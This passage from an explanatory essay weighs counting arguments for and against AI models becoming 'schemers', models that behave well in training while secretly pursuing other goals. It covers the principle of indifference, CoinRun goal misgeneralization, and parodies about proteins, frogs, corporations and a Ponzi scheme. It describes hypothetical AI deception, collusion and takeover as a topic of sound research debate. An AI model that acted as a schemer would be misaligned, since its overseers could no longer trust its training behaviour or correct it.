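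There are two reasons for caution about these estimates. First, the simplest form of the method usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved it, but they don't know how close their estimates now are to the true volume. Second, they measured the volume around one network at a time. If there were enough bad networks, they could take up more volume in total even if each had little volume around it.

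The most common networks that fit a dataset, those with the largest volume, don't always generalize best either. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, the networks that training finds from a small dataset may have the largest volume of all those that fit it. Networks trained on more data also fit the small dataset and generalize better, but they can have a smaller volume.

For questions about goals, the most relevant networks may be those close to a model that has already learned to predict text, since developers usually start from such a model when they shape a chatbot's behavior. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to the parameters of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tried 1,000 changes per model and tested the results on math problems. The larger the model, the larger the share of changes that improved its score by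 a given amount. In a small experiment with curves, they also found that good solutions were very rare near the starting point of a network with no earlier training.

Gan and Isola then used guessing as a training method. They made thousands of random changes to a model, kept the 50 best-scoring versions and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard methods with the same amount of training computation, though part of the improvement came from better formatting of the answers. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

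These experiments show that we can't predict what training produces by giving every function equal weight. Even the guessed LeNets, which no optimizer had adjusted, did far better than a random function would. But nobody has measured what share of the well-trained, capable models are schemers. In principle, someone could use Gan and Isola's method to draw thousands of variants of a capable model, keep those that do well in training, and count the schemers. The first steps are already possible, but counting the schemers requires a reliable test for scheming, and high scores on math problems don't provide one.

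### What training does to goals

Experiments with a video game called CoinRun give more direct evidence about goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved the coin, they found that the network had learned to go right instead of getting the coin. But when they put the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the network learned to go for the coin.

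If we counted every possible goal equally, we would expect neither result. Astronomically many strange rules fit the original levels, yet the network learned a simple one. A few percent of randomized levels rule out "go right", but they still leave astronomically many strange rules, such as going for the coin in every layout that came up in training and doing something else in all others. The network learned the intended rule anyway. This is encouraging for developers who can think of the right cases to vary. The variation was necessary, though, because the network learned the wrong goal when both goals fit the training levels.

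Moving the coin corrects a network whose goal is to go right, because the network then fails to reach the coin. It wouldn't correct a schemer, which goes to the coin wherever it is.

We can ask which habits spread during reinforcement learning instead of how many goals are possible. Habits that help with every task may have an advantage when the tasks are varied. Suppose 1,000 rounds of training are split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 500 rounds of reinforcement if there are two kinds, but only 10 if there are 100. A habit of working out what the grader wants and doing it can be useful in all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

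*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of how reward-seeking might spread in this kind of training. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that seek reward and those that don't, and follows how the share of each changes, under assumptions that it describes as possibly unrealistic. The result resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use for traits that spread through a population. In its simplest form, each round changes the odds of a trait by the ratio of the rewards:

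new odds = old odds × (average reward with the trait ÷ average reward without it).

If a trait appears in one attempt in a hundred and earns 10% more reward, it takes about 48 rounds to reach half of all attempts. If it starts in one attempt in a million, it takes about 145. Being 10,000 times rarer at the start adds only about 97 rounds, so a modest advantage in reward can make up for being extremely rare, much as in Carlsmith's example of steps that each halve the remaining goals. But a trait that never appears in any attempt can't spread, no matter how many possible goals would produce it.

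In the same equation, if a schemer and a well-meaning model earn exactly the same reward, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. Which of them training produces would then depend on how common each was at the start, which nobody has measured. If scheming earns even slightly less reward because of the extra reasoning it takes, the odds shift against it every round.

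## Whether counting is a reasonable default under ignorance

Nobody knows how common schemers are among capable models that score well in training, so researchers have to decide what to believe in the meantime. Hubinger objected that the overfitting parody counts the wrong things. Carlsmith instead accepts that his reasoning would have led someone who knew nothing about SGD to take overfitting seriously, but he doesn't think this discredits the reasoning. He thinks a rough count is a sensible starting point when there is nothing better, even though it will sometimes mislead.

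### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. Novack's version, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, is that if you have no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, you shouldn't believe either one more than the other.

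The rule works for dice because people make them fair, but it fails even there if we describe the outcomes differently. A falling die can turn about three axes, and if every final orientation were equally likely, it would hardly ever come to rest flat on a face. If we instead count only two outcomes, six or not six, the rule gives a six a chance of 1/2. It gives each of the other five numbers a chance of 1/2 in the same way, so the six chances add up to 3 instead of 1.

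Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* describes a well-known example by Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, so their volumes go up to 8 cubic centimeters. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less? If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a side of 1 cm has a volume of 1 cubic centimeter, so if every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

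Belrose and Pope quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks the most common response to such paradoxes is to declare the principle false. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that people who adopt an indifference principle usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because the odds are known, while someone who has no idea what the odds are faces uncertainty. Assigning equal odds in the second case hides the difference.

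The principle still has defenders. Roger White argues that we don't have equal reason to believe the alternatives in the paradoxical cases, so the principle doesn't apply to them. Novack also defends the principle, but thinks White relies on false premises.

### Three answers about one chord

The May 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to argue against indifference. The paradox involves an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

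| How to pick the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them. | Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The second point must fall on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. | The point must be in the half of the radius nearer the center. | 1/2 |
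| Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. | The point must fall inside a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area. | 1/4 |

All three methods spread probability evenly, but over different things. For example, a circle has more area near its edge than near its center, so midpoints picked at random tend to lie far from the center, where they give short chords. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the chord is picked.

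The post mainly argues that "random" means nothing for AI systems either unless we know something about the process that produces them. Counting possible goals replaces a complicated mind with a much simpler description, which the post compares to flattening a globe into a map. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though Africa is about fourteen times larger. Similarly, a kind of mind that takes up most of the space of goals might be rare among the minds that training produces.

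Carlsmith's gold coin example shows how much the description matters. If its four types of model, only one of which is a schemer, are equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 1/4. If we only distinguish schemers from non-schemers, it is 1/2, and if we count individual goals, it is close to 1. (Carlsmith's own estimate is also 25%, but he didn't get it this way.)

We can still find out which answer is right by learning how the chords are picked. If a machine spins a pointer twice to choose two points on the circle, the answer is 1/3. We also know a good deal about how neural networks are produced, since developers choose the distribution of the starting parameters and the rule for changing them, but it is hard to calculate which networks will result.

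### Where Bob had dinner

Carlsmith defends counting with an example. All we know about Bob is that he went to a restaurant on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91%. If every cuisine is equally likely, it is 33%. Carlsmith says that the probability should be "hefty", without choosing between these numbers, and that it would be strange to feel confident that Bob ate at a non-Chinese restaurant.

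Now suppose we learn that Bob played golf one afternoon the week before, because he likes it better. The town has 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room, so the same reasoning would have made a movie look likely. Carlsmith doubts that learning this should change our guess about dinner much. People who are ignorant and spread their probability across the options will often give substantial probability to things that turn out false, and one such error doesn't show that they had a better method available.

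Overfitting corresponds to the golf. Carlsmith accepts that someone who knew all about the paradoxes of indifference, but nothing about how networks behave, should have given overfitting a substantial probability. He doesn't think that person should have been very surprised if SGD had turned out to overfit.

This seems right about the state of knowledge before the evidence came in. It is less clear why the number of restaurants should matter, since Carlsmith doesn't assume Bob picks one at random. In his report, Carlsmith suggests that more restaurants of one kind means more variation in quality among them. Suppose Bob always goes to the best restaurant in town, and cuisine has nothing to do with quality. The best of the 1,101 restaurants then has a 91% chance of being Chinese, even though Bob's choice isn't random. Similarly, if SGD favors one of the high-scoring models, and each is equally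 likely to be the one it favors, then that model is probably a schemer.

But if Bob cares about cuisine, all the Chinese restaurants become more or less likely choices together, and their number matters much less. Schemers have something in common too, since they all need extra reasoning about when to behave. Carlsmith makes this point himself and says it tempts him to spread his probability over cuisines instead of restaurants.

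He also doesn't mention that the number of restaurants is evidence about local tastes. A town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because people there keep eating in them, and Bob is a local. Nothing comparable connects the number of possible goals to what SGD tends to find. If a computer had merely made up the 1,101 restaurant names, we would learn very little about Bob from the share that were Chinese. Some of the appeal of "hefty" probably comes from the real restaurants being evidence about Bob's tastes.

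The case for counting also depends on how often it has given wrong predictions. Thousands of networks have generalized when counting would have predicted otherwise, but this may amount to a single failure, just as Bob playing golf every week shows only one preference. Failures on different subjects would be stronger evidence against counting. The CoinRun experiments are arguably a second failure, since counting goals would have given the wrong prediction there too. If Bob also passed over the most common option when he chose holidays, books and pets, we would eventually stop counting restaurants to guess where he eats.

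### The murderer in a town of 1,000

Carlsmith thinks critics of the principle of indifference should say what to do instead. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, what is the probability that it's Mortimer P. Snodgrass? If you wake up in one of a thousand white rooms, what is the probability that it's room 734? It is tempting to say about one in a thousand in both cases, even though nobody designed the town or the rooms to give fair results, as they did with dice. Carlsmith would find the critique more convincing if critics explained cases like these and why the same reasoning shouldn't lead to a substantial probability of scheming.

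Belrose answered that a detective who used demographic facts would do better than one who suspected everyone equally. A neural network trained to identify murderers without any information about the suspects would learn to spread its probability evenly over people, but only because its loss was defined over people. Detectives have a reason to divide the possibilities by person, since they want to catch one individual and spare the others. Belrose sees no such privileged way to divide up goals. Her general advice is to "scrounge up whatever evidence you have" and look for the best explanation of it.

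That is a good answer about the murderer, though a less complete one about the rooms, where there is no evidence to find. But neither example supports a claim as strong as the counting argument for scheming needs. Almost any sensible way of assigning probabilities to the suspects makes Mortimer unlikely, because at most ten people can each have a probability of 10% or more. A commenter called Larks gave the similar example that the first person you meet at school is unlikely to be any particular person. Wilcox (2019) also relies on this intuition in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, arguing that our confidence in any particular outcome should fall as we add more possible outcomes.

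The counting argument for scheming adds up the probabilities of many goals that are each unlikely and concludes that the model probably has one of them. This reasoning sometimes works. Suppose one of a town's 1,000 residents committed a murder. If 900 of them own bicycles, the murderer probably does too, as long as cycling has nothing to do with murder. But if 900 of them are children under ten, the murderer is almost certainly one of the other 100. To use the number of schemer-like goals, we would need to know that SGD is no more or less likely to produce a goal because it is schemer-like.

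### A bias that would also rule out schemers

Carlsmith considers two readings of Belrose and Pope's parody. They might mean that this style of reasoning fails, since it wrongly predicted overfitting, and so it shouldn't make anyone worry about scheming. Carlsmith answers this with the example of Bob. Or they might mean that SGD has a known bias, revealed by how well networks generalize, and that this bias also works against schemers. We would then no longer be ignorant, so the best default under ignorance would hardly matter. It would be like learning that Bob once visited another city full of Chinese restaurants and went out of his way to find a Mexican one.

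Carlsmith finds the claim about a known bias much more interesting, and says he would gladly pay counting arguments less attention if someone could support it. The argument would go like this:

1. Networks generalize because SGD prefers models with some property X.
2. Non-schemers have X and schemers lack it.
3. So SGD prefers non-schemers.

Nobody can check either premise until someone specifies X. Carlsmith considers a few candidates. X might be "naturalness", but it is unclear whether schemers are unnatural in the relevant sense. X might be similar behavior on training data and new data, but a schemer has this in one sense, because it pursues the same goal on both. He takes simplicity most seriously. It helps explain why networks don't overfit, but according to the simplicity argument it could favor schemers.

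Belrose and Pope write that deep learning favors networks that "generalize the way humans want", which might seem to supply an X. A comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that this gets the explanation backwards, because SGD's biases almost certainly have nothing to do with what people want. Rather, people have learned to predict those biases fairly well, and when a network generalizes badly, they change the training data and try again. The CoinRun experimenters, for example, did this when their network learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Carlsmith also wants to know what any proposed X predicts about models that learn the wrong goal without scheming.

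The post names two more specific biases. One is toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes little. But both useful models and schemers sometimes have to respond sharply to small changes in input. For example, adding "not" to an instruction can reverse what a model should do.

The other bias concerns depth. Belrose and Pope say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make it hard to build the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming needs. If so, long chains of reasoning should be hard to build for any purpose. A model that can plan a complicated project has already overcome this difficulty, perhaps by writing out its reasoning instead of doing everything in one pass through the network. Both biases are possible values of X that people could investigate, but neither clearly separates schemers from capable models that don't scheme.

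### Whether goals are basic enough to count

The principle of indifference might fail in general but still work for certain quantities. If it worked for goals but not for functions, that would be a relevant difference between scheming and overfitting. Huemer proposed a restriction of this kind in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). Under his proposal, when one quantity explains another, we may spread probability evenly only over the values of the explanatory quantity, and we must derive the probabilities of the other from it.

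Suppose a machine in the cube factory cuts a rod to a random length and builds a cube with sides of that length. The length explains the volume, so the chance that the sides are 1 cm or less is 1/2. If the machine instead pours a random amount of metal and presses it into a cube, the volume explains the length, and the chance is 1/8.

Huemer was trying to explain why we can learn from experience. In *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, a plain-language version of his paper, he uses the example of observing honey badgers. Suppose the first ten you meet are all mean. There are 2,048 possible sequences of mean and not-mean for eleven badgers, and only two start with ten mean badgers, one in which the eleventh is mean and one in which it isn't. So if every sequence is equally likely, the chance that the next badger is mean is still 1/2, and you have learned nothing about it from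 the first ten.

We could instead give equal probability to every possible value of the underlying chance that a badger is mean. By Laplace's formula, the probability that the next badger is mean after *n* mean badgers in a row is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12 for the eleventh badger after ten mean ones. If the underlying chance explains the sequence, this is the calculation that Huemer's restriction allows.

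Treating all answer sheets for the addition problems as equally likely is the same mistake as treating all sequences of badgers as equally likely. It makes the 992 known answers irrelevant to the next one. A network's answers depend on how it works inside, so Huemer's restriction would rule out counting functions. But if a model's goal explains its behavior, counting goals might still be allowed, and the parody would not undermine the argument it was meant to test.

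Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view, but they consider this defense in case a reader accepts it. They call the view that goals are explanatorily basic "goal realism" and associate it with a picture in which a model has a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. They quote Carlsmith for this picture, though he was describing how some other people talk. They instead hold "goal reductionism", the view that a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that its "goal" is our summary of the resulting behavior. On this view, behavior is more basic than goals, so goals are no more basic than functions.

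One of their reasons is that a separate slot for the goal would be inefficient. An engine that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its actual goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from reusable parts.

Another reason is that a goal inside a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It probably wouldn't pick one that blackmails the hospital into canceling all surgery, because the scorer learned from past medical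 plans and wouldn't give blackmail especially low scores. So searching hard for a low score needn't lead to scheming. But the planner only picks from a list, and they concede that real inner goals are unlikely to work so simply.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued against natural selection on the grounds that it can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots. They reply that there is no precise fact about which of these a frog aims at, and that evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. A commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that whatever in the frog's brain makes it snap can be real even if nothing settles whether it represents flies or dots. Good behavior in likely situations is also limited reassurance, because people worry that a schemer will behave well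 in familiar situations and badly when it gets a rare chance at power.

Carlsmith has heard little reason to accept Huemer's restriction, so he doesn't much care whether goals satisfy it. But he thinks goals explain behavior fairly robustly. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there and has some representation of that goal and of how the flight will achieve it. If AI systems plan like this, they have goals in a strong enough sense. If talk of their goals is only a loose way of speaking, he agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis. He also takes seriously the possibility that a model's motives are a tangle of habits and impulses, which he says would make it harder for training to turn a model with short-term aims into a schemer.

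Even if Carlsmith is right about explanation, Huemer's restriction doesn't clearly permit counting goals. A goal may explain what a trained model does, but training explains why the model has that goal. By Huemer's rule, we should therefore work out the probabilities of goals from the training process and the random starting parameters. Developers choose the distribution those parameters are drawn from, so we don't need the principle of indifference to assign probabilities to them. But this is the same calculation that Hubinger and Turner both thought was infeasible.

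### Weak evidence or none

Matthew Barnett took a position between Carlsmith's "hefty" and the "no evidence" in Belrose and Pope's title. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he called the strict argument very weak because it relies on treating all goals as equally likely. He thought the hazy argument, which requires only substantial weight, was stronger but still weak evidence, partly because the same reasoning fails for deep learning in other contexts. He still counted it as some evidence, and thought the title and the figure of 0.1% were both too strong. Belrose replied that it is fine to say "no evidence" when the amount is negligible.

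The disagreement may only be about what counts as negligible, but Belrose and Pope also object in principle. In another reply under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they say they are attacking the idea that equal probabilities are a "safe default" when we lack better information. They think the hazy argument still relies on something close to equal probabilities, and is just less clear about what those probabilities apply to.

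Carlsmith's example of staff pay rises suggests that we would worry less about scheming if only one peculiar goal could lead to it. It's therefore hard to accept that the number of such goals is irrelevant, but we can't infer from this how much to worry when many goals could lead to scheming.

One commenter thought that counting arguments are, overall, very slight evidence *against* scheming, because people who have thought about scheming for years should have found better arguments by now if it were a real danger. This reasoning is persuasive only if better arguments would be easy to find. They could be hard to find whether or not the danger is real, because so little is known about what SGD favors.

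There are also reasons besides counting to consider the hypothesis. Another commenter noted that people under selection pressure, such as job-seekers and politicians, often misrepresent their motives to get ahead. Turner objected that a table of memorized answers can also be under "selection pressure" to give good answers in training, but nobody expects it to scheme. He thought the comparison with people would be useful only if training produces the kind of reasoning that makes people misrepresent themselves, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

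### Whether rejecting counting means rejecting probability

A commenter on the May 2026 post objected that its argument would apply to all probabilities about new situations, so it shouldn't have singled out counting. The author replied that probability theory covers how to revise beliefs but not where to start, and that counting goals is a poor way to choose a starting point and can make people overconfident. The author thought counting arguments deserve some weight, but less the further they are from how people train AI systems.

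Another commenter argued that this only moves the problem up a level, because there are many ways to describe the space of possible minds, and minds that value human happiness take up little room in almost all of them. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". The reply is fair, because "almost all" has no definite meaning without a measure on the descriptions.

The same commenter gave the first numbers that came to mind. The chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network is friendly might be one in 10^9,999. For a network that first learned to predict text, it might be about 20%, and after further training perhaps 50%. The commenter argued that counting provides some information, but that nearly all the work is in figuring out what training does. If these numbers are even roughly right, though, the starting count has almost no influence on the final estimate,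 so discussing it would not help two people who disagree about the 50%.

Enough evidence can make the starting point unimportant. One participant pointed out that people who start with different methods of picking the chord would still come to agree on its position if they received enough data about it. The usual data about scheming are good test results, which a schemer would also try to produce, so disagreements about the starting point can last much longer.

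The author, when asked, said that total ignorance should not mean a 50% chance, and suggested that some uncertainty may be too deep to express as a single number. The commenter replied with a bet about a separate world whose fate can't affect us. You get a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone there, and you pay one cent if it does. Refusing would be absurd, and anyone who accepts seems to be using a probability.

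The author conceded that the bets a person would accept imply something about the probabilities that person assigns. But this bet implies very little, because it is worth taking for anyone who cares only about the average payoff and thinks the chance of survival is above one in 100 billion. Bets at closer to even odds would reveal more, but the author would rather not take them.

Someone with this attitude can use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For the chord, the three methods give a range of 1/4 to 1/2, and for Bob's Chinese dinner the range is 33% to 91%. Wilcox argues against answering ignorance with wide ranges, but using them lets a person give up the principle of indifference without giving up probability. For scheming, different ways of counting types and goals gave probabilities from 25% to near certainty, and a large enough penalty for the extra reasoning could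 bring the lower end close to zero. A developer deciding how much to spend on precautions would learn almost nothing from a range that wide.

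## Parodies of other arguments for and against AI risk

Writers on both sides of the debate over AI risk use parodies. Critics of the arguments for risk have compared them to creationism, a philosopher's attack on Darwin, and the idea that corporations will end the world. Critics of optimism about AI have written parodies about a fictional Ponzi scheme and an alien starship.

### Possible minds and possible proteins

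Creationists, who believe that God made living things in roughly their present form, argue that working proteins are far too rare for nature to have found any by chance. A famous version compares finding one by chance to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, thinks a central argument for AI catastrophe makes the same mistake.

| Step | Minds | Proteins |
|---|---|---|
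| 1 | The number of possible minds is astronomically large. | The number of possible proteins is astronomically large. |
| 2 | Almost none of them have goals that people could live with. | Almost none of them do anything useful. |
| 3 | So developers will practically never build an AI with such goals. | So nature could practically never have found a working protein. |

The conclusion about proteins is false because evolution doesn't draw them at random. Suppose a protein is a chain of 100 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 kinds, and only one chain works. A random chain has a one in 20^100 chance of working, or about one in 10^130. But if a process tries random amino acids at one position at a time and keeps each correct one, each position takes 20 tries on average, and the whole chain takes about 2,000. Real evolution can't always work this way, since a half-right protein may do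 nothing, but it can modify proteins that already work. Gyges notes that the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar.

Gyges argues that AI developers aren't drawing minds at random either, because they start their search from existing models and from data that people produced.

It is less clear that anyone thinks they are. Gyges's main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most prominent writers on AI risk. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that any claim about all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Gyges accepts that this could be meant to show only that strange minds are possible. In 2013, Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with a randomly generated goal would do nothing we find worthwhile. Gyges finds this "pretty conclusive" evidence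 of a counting argument. But Yudkowsky was describing what would happen if the goal were random, without claiming that it will be.

Gyges also quotes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which calls a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Gyges thinks the phrase makes sense only for a random draw from a huge space. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a hostile reply by the founders of the startup Mechanize, quotes more of the passage. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that there is no simple relationship between what developers intend, what training teaches, which motives the AI develops and what it does with them once it has more power. This claim about training may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on a random draw.

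The best reply to the protein parody is that training may not be able to remove bad goals the way natural selection removes bad proteins. If a protein doesn't do its job, the animal may die. But training rewards behavior, and as Byrnes argued, a model with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as evidence for their own side, since it would have been hard to predict that natural selection would produce a species that enjoys ice cream.

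Barnett and colleagues reject that use of evolution. They say that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network. They think gradient descent is more like how a brain learns. For example, people who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. A commenter answered that gradient descent adjusts all those parameters through a loss function and an update rule simple enough to fit into DNA, so developers have less fine control than it seems.

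So the parody succeeds against any argument that relies only on the number of possible minds, and Yudkowsky has sometimes written as if that number mattered a great deal. The parody doesn't affect the argument that training rewards behavior without determining the goals behind it.

Gyges finds the same mistake among people who think AI can't work. By Gyges's account, Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, partly because even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Gyges replies that this reasoning would also rule out autocorrect. A phone can't check every possible message at each keypress, but it doesn't need to, because people write only a tiny, fairly predictable share of them.

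### Why most clever animals have legs

The person who wrote the post on Bertrand's paradox used biology in a 2026 comment to argue against a more careful version of the counting argument. The comment was part of the exchange with the commenter who put the chance of a random friendly superintelligence at one in 10^9,999. That commenter argued roughly that, of all the possible parameter settings for a gigantic network with a fixed design, some produce a superintelligence, but hardly any of those superintelligences are friendly. The commenter concluded that a superintelligence will almost certainly be unfriendly unless someone adds a lot of very specific information about which settings to prefer.

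The parody applies the same steps to organisms. Of all the genomes that could produce an organism, some produce organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of those organisms have legs, because most are just blobs of brain. The conclusion is that an animal smarter than a mouse will almost certainly have no legs. Dolphins fit this prediction, but cats, crows, elephants and people don't.

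The parody's premise about blobs is open to doubt, because nobody has counted the genomes, and a blob of brain that can't feed itself may not survive long enough to count as an organism. The argument being parodied shares the first problem, since nobody has counted the friendly networks.

A better reply is that legs help an animal find food and escape predators, so natural selection favors them on almost any dry land. Training may reward only the appearance of friendliness, whereas an animal needs real legs to run away. This difference is relevant, but it is again a claim about selection and doesn't depend on the number of networks.

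The parody also undermines the last step of the commenter's argument. Evolution produced legs without anyone specifying them, because the ground and the predators were enough. Human text and feedback might similarly be enough to make friendliness likely, or they might not. The author claimed only that we don't really know how hard it is to create a selection process that reliably produces AI that won't kill us. The parody supports that conclusion, and none of the replies weakens it.

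The commenter had defended the count as some evidence by comparing it to a warning sign in medicine. A growing, diffuse mole is more worrying than one that isn't, although only a proper examination can show whether it is cancer. Such a mole is a warning sign because doctors have seen many of them and know how often they turn out to be cancer. Nobody has a comparable record of how often training produces the most numerous kind of network, apart from cases like overfitting, where the count gave the wrong answer.

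### Frogs that snap at black dots

Belrose and Pope's remarks about Fodor's frogs in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also work as a parody. They think AI pessimists reason as Fodor did when he attacked natural selection.

| Step | AI | Frogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model with the intended goal and one with a close substitute get the same score in training. | A frog that aims at flies and one that aims at small black dots catch the same number of flies. |
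| 2 | So training favors neither. | So natural selection favors neither. |
| 3 | However varied the training, some other substitute would fit it equally well. | However varied the frogs' surroundings, some other substitute would fit them equally well. |
| 4 | So getting a model with the intended goal is nearly impossible. | So natural selection can't explain what frogs are like. |

Fodor believed the conclusion about frogs, but almost no biologist does, so most readers will think it is false, and the argument seems to prove too much.

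But the two conclusions don't match. The conclusion about AI concerns what the model wants, and the matching conclusion about evolution is that natural selection doesn't settle whether frogs aim at flies or at dots. Belrose and Pope themselves accept something close to this. Fodor reached a clearly false conclusion only by going further and inferring from this that the theory of natural selection is in trouble. The corresponding step about AI would be to infer that training can't produce useful models, but pessimists expect training to produce very useful models whose goals may differ from the intended ones.

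Whether a frog aims at flies or at dots can also matter in practice. In a pond where nearly every black dot is a fly, both kinds of frog eat well. If someone starts flicking black pellets over the water, only the frogs that aim at dots go hungry. The CoinRun network that learned to go right was like a frog that aims at dots.

The parody is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a system must have one exact goal inside it before it can behave well, but it doesn't refute the argument for risk. People still disagree about whether powerful AI systems will meet situations unlike those in training, where the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different behavior.

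### Corporations that should have ended the world

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) took the argument for AI catastrophe, as she understood it from many conversations, and replaced "AI systems" with "corporations".

| Step | AI systems | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed behavior is valuable. | Corporations are probably goal-directed, for the same reason. |
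| 2 | Their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, because nobody can specify human values well enough or reliably give a system the goal they intended. | The same is true of corporations, which may just maximize revenue. |
| 3 | They will be able to take control of the future, because they are far more intelligent than people. | Corporations can do this too, because they are far more capable than any one person. |
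| 4 | So the future will very likely be bad. | So the future will very likely be bad. |

Grace admits that a couple of parts of the argument don't apply to corporations. For example, people worry that training will produce a goal-directed AI by accident, but nobody founds a corporation by accident. She doesn't think those parts are essential. She also agrees that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but says we don't generally think corporations will destroy us.

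She expects people to reply that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to take over. She responds that the original argument should then include those points, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

Some of her critics did revise the argument. They argued that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each employs relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. (Even a company with two million employees employs only about one in every 4,000 people alive.) Their revised claim is that developers will keep building more capable systems until some of them can overpower everyone, rather than that AI somewhat smarter than a person will be dangerous. They think economic competition might also end very badly, but far more slowly.

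This is a good reply because the difference in scale would explain why corporations haven't taken over. Grace's own essay supports part of it. She argues that humans are powerful because they share knowledge, so we shouldn't expect an AI slightly smarter than one person to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. But she guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating with each other.

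Another parody tests the revised argument. A commenter observed that weapons have made individual soldiers increasingly powerful. The Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably do it with far fewer. By the same reasoning, one soldier should eventually be able to conquer the world. That hasn't happened, because everyone else's weapons improved too, and because people planning a coup find it hard to trust each other. Getting stronger therefore isn't enough to ensure that one side eventually wins. The commenter thought the crucial question was whether AI systems would collude by default, which might be easier for copies of the same system than for soldiers. The critics replied that collusion wasn't the only danger, and that they expected AI to improve much faster than people learn to deal with it.

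It isn't clear that the conclusion about corporations is false. They haven't destroyed the world so far, but step 4 is about the future. One reader suspected that some people who fear AI would say that powerful corporations scare them almost as much. Another pointed out that governments are more powerful than any corporation, and that they built nuclear arsenals and came close to using them several times. The parody is no objection for someone who thinks human organizations may well end civilization. For most other people, it shows that the argument was incomplete as Grace stated it and has to rely mostly on the premise about scale.

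The same essay contains a smaller parody about faces. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are "fragile", meaning that an AI whose values left out boredom, for example, might fill the future with one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in this sense too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom.

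Her critics answered that an image generator only has to produce faces like those it has seen, whereas a superhuman AI would have to look for results better than any example. When a program searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result isn't a face. The parody does show that the gaps in a list written by hand are a poor guide to the errors of a trained network, but not what happens when a powerful system searches hard for whatever scores best.

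### A Ponzi scheme with a perfect record

Optimists often point out that AI has mostly behaved well so far. *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (Yudkowsky, 2024) parodies a crude version of this argument. In its dialogue, a spokesman for Bernie Bankman's investment firm tells an audience to ignore theories and look at the returns. The firm is a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money.

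| Step | AI | The Ponzi scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI models so far have mostly been nice, and none has wiped out humanity. | Every past investor got back 144% of their money after two years. |
| 2 | To predict anything else, you need theories about the hidden motives of future models. | To predict anything else, you need theories about Bankman's hidden motives and accounts. |
| 3 | Observation is more reliable than theory. | Observation is more reliable than theory. |
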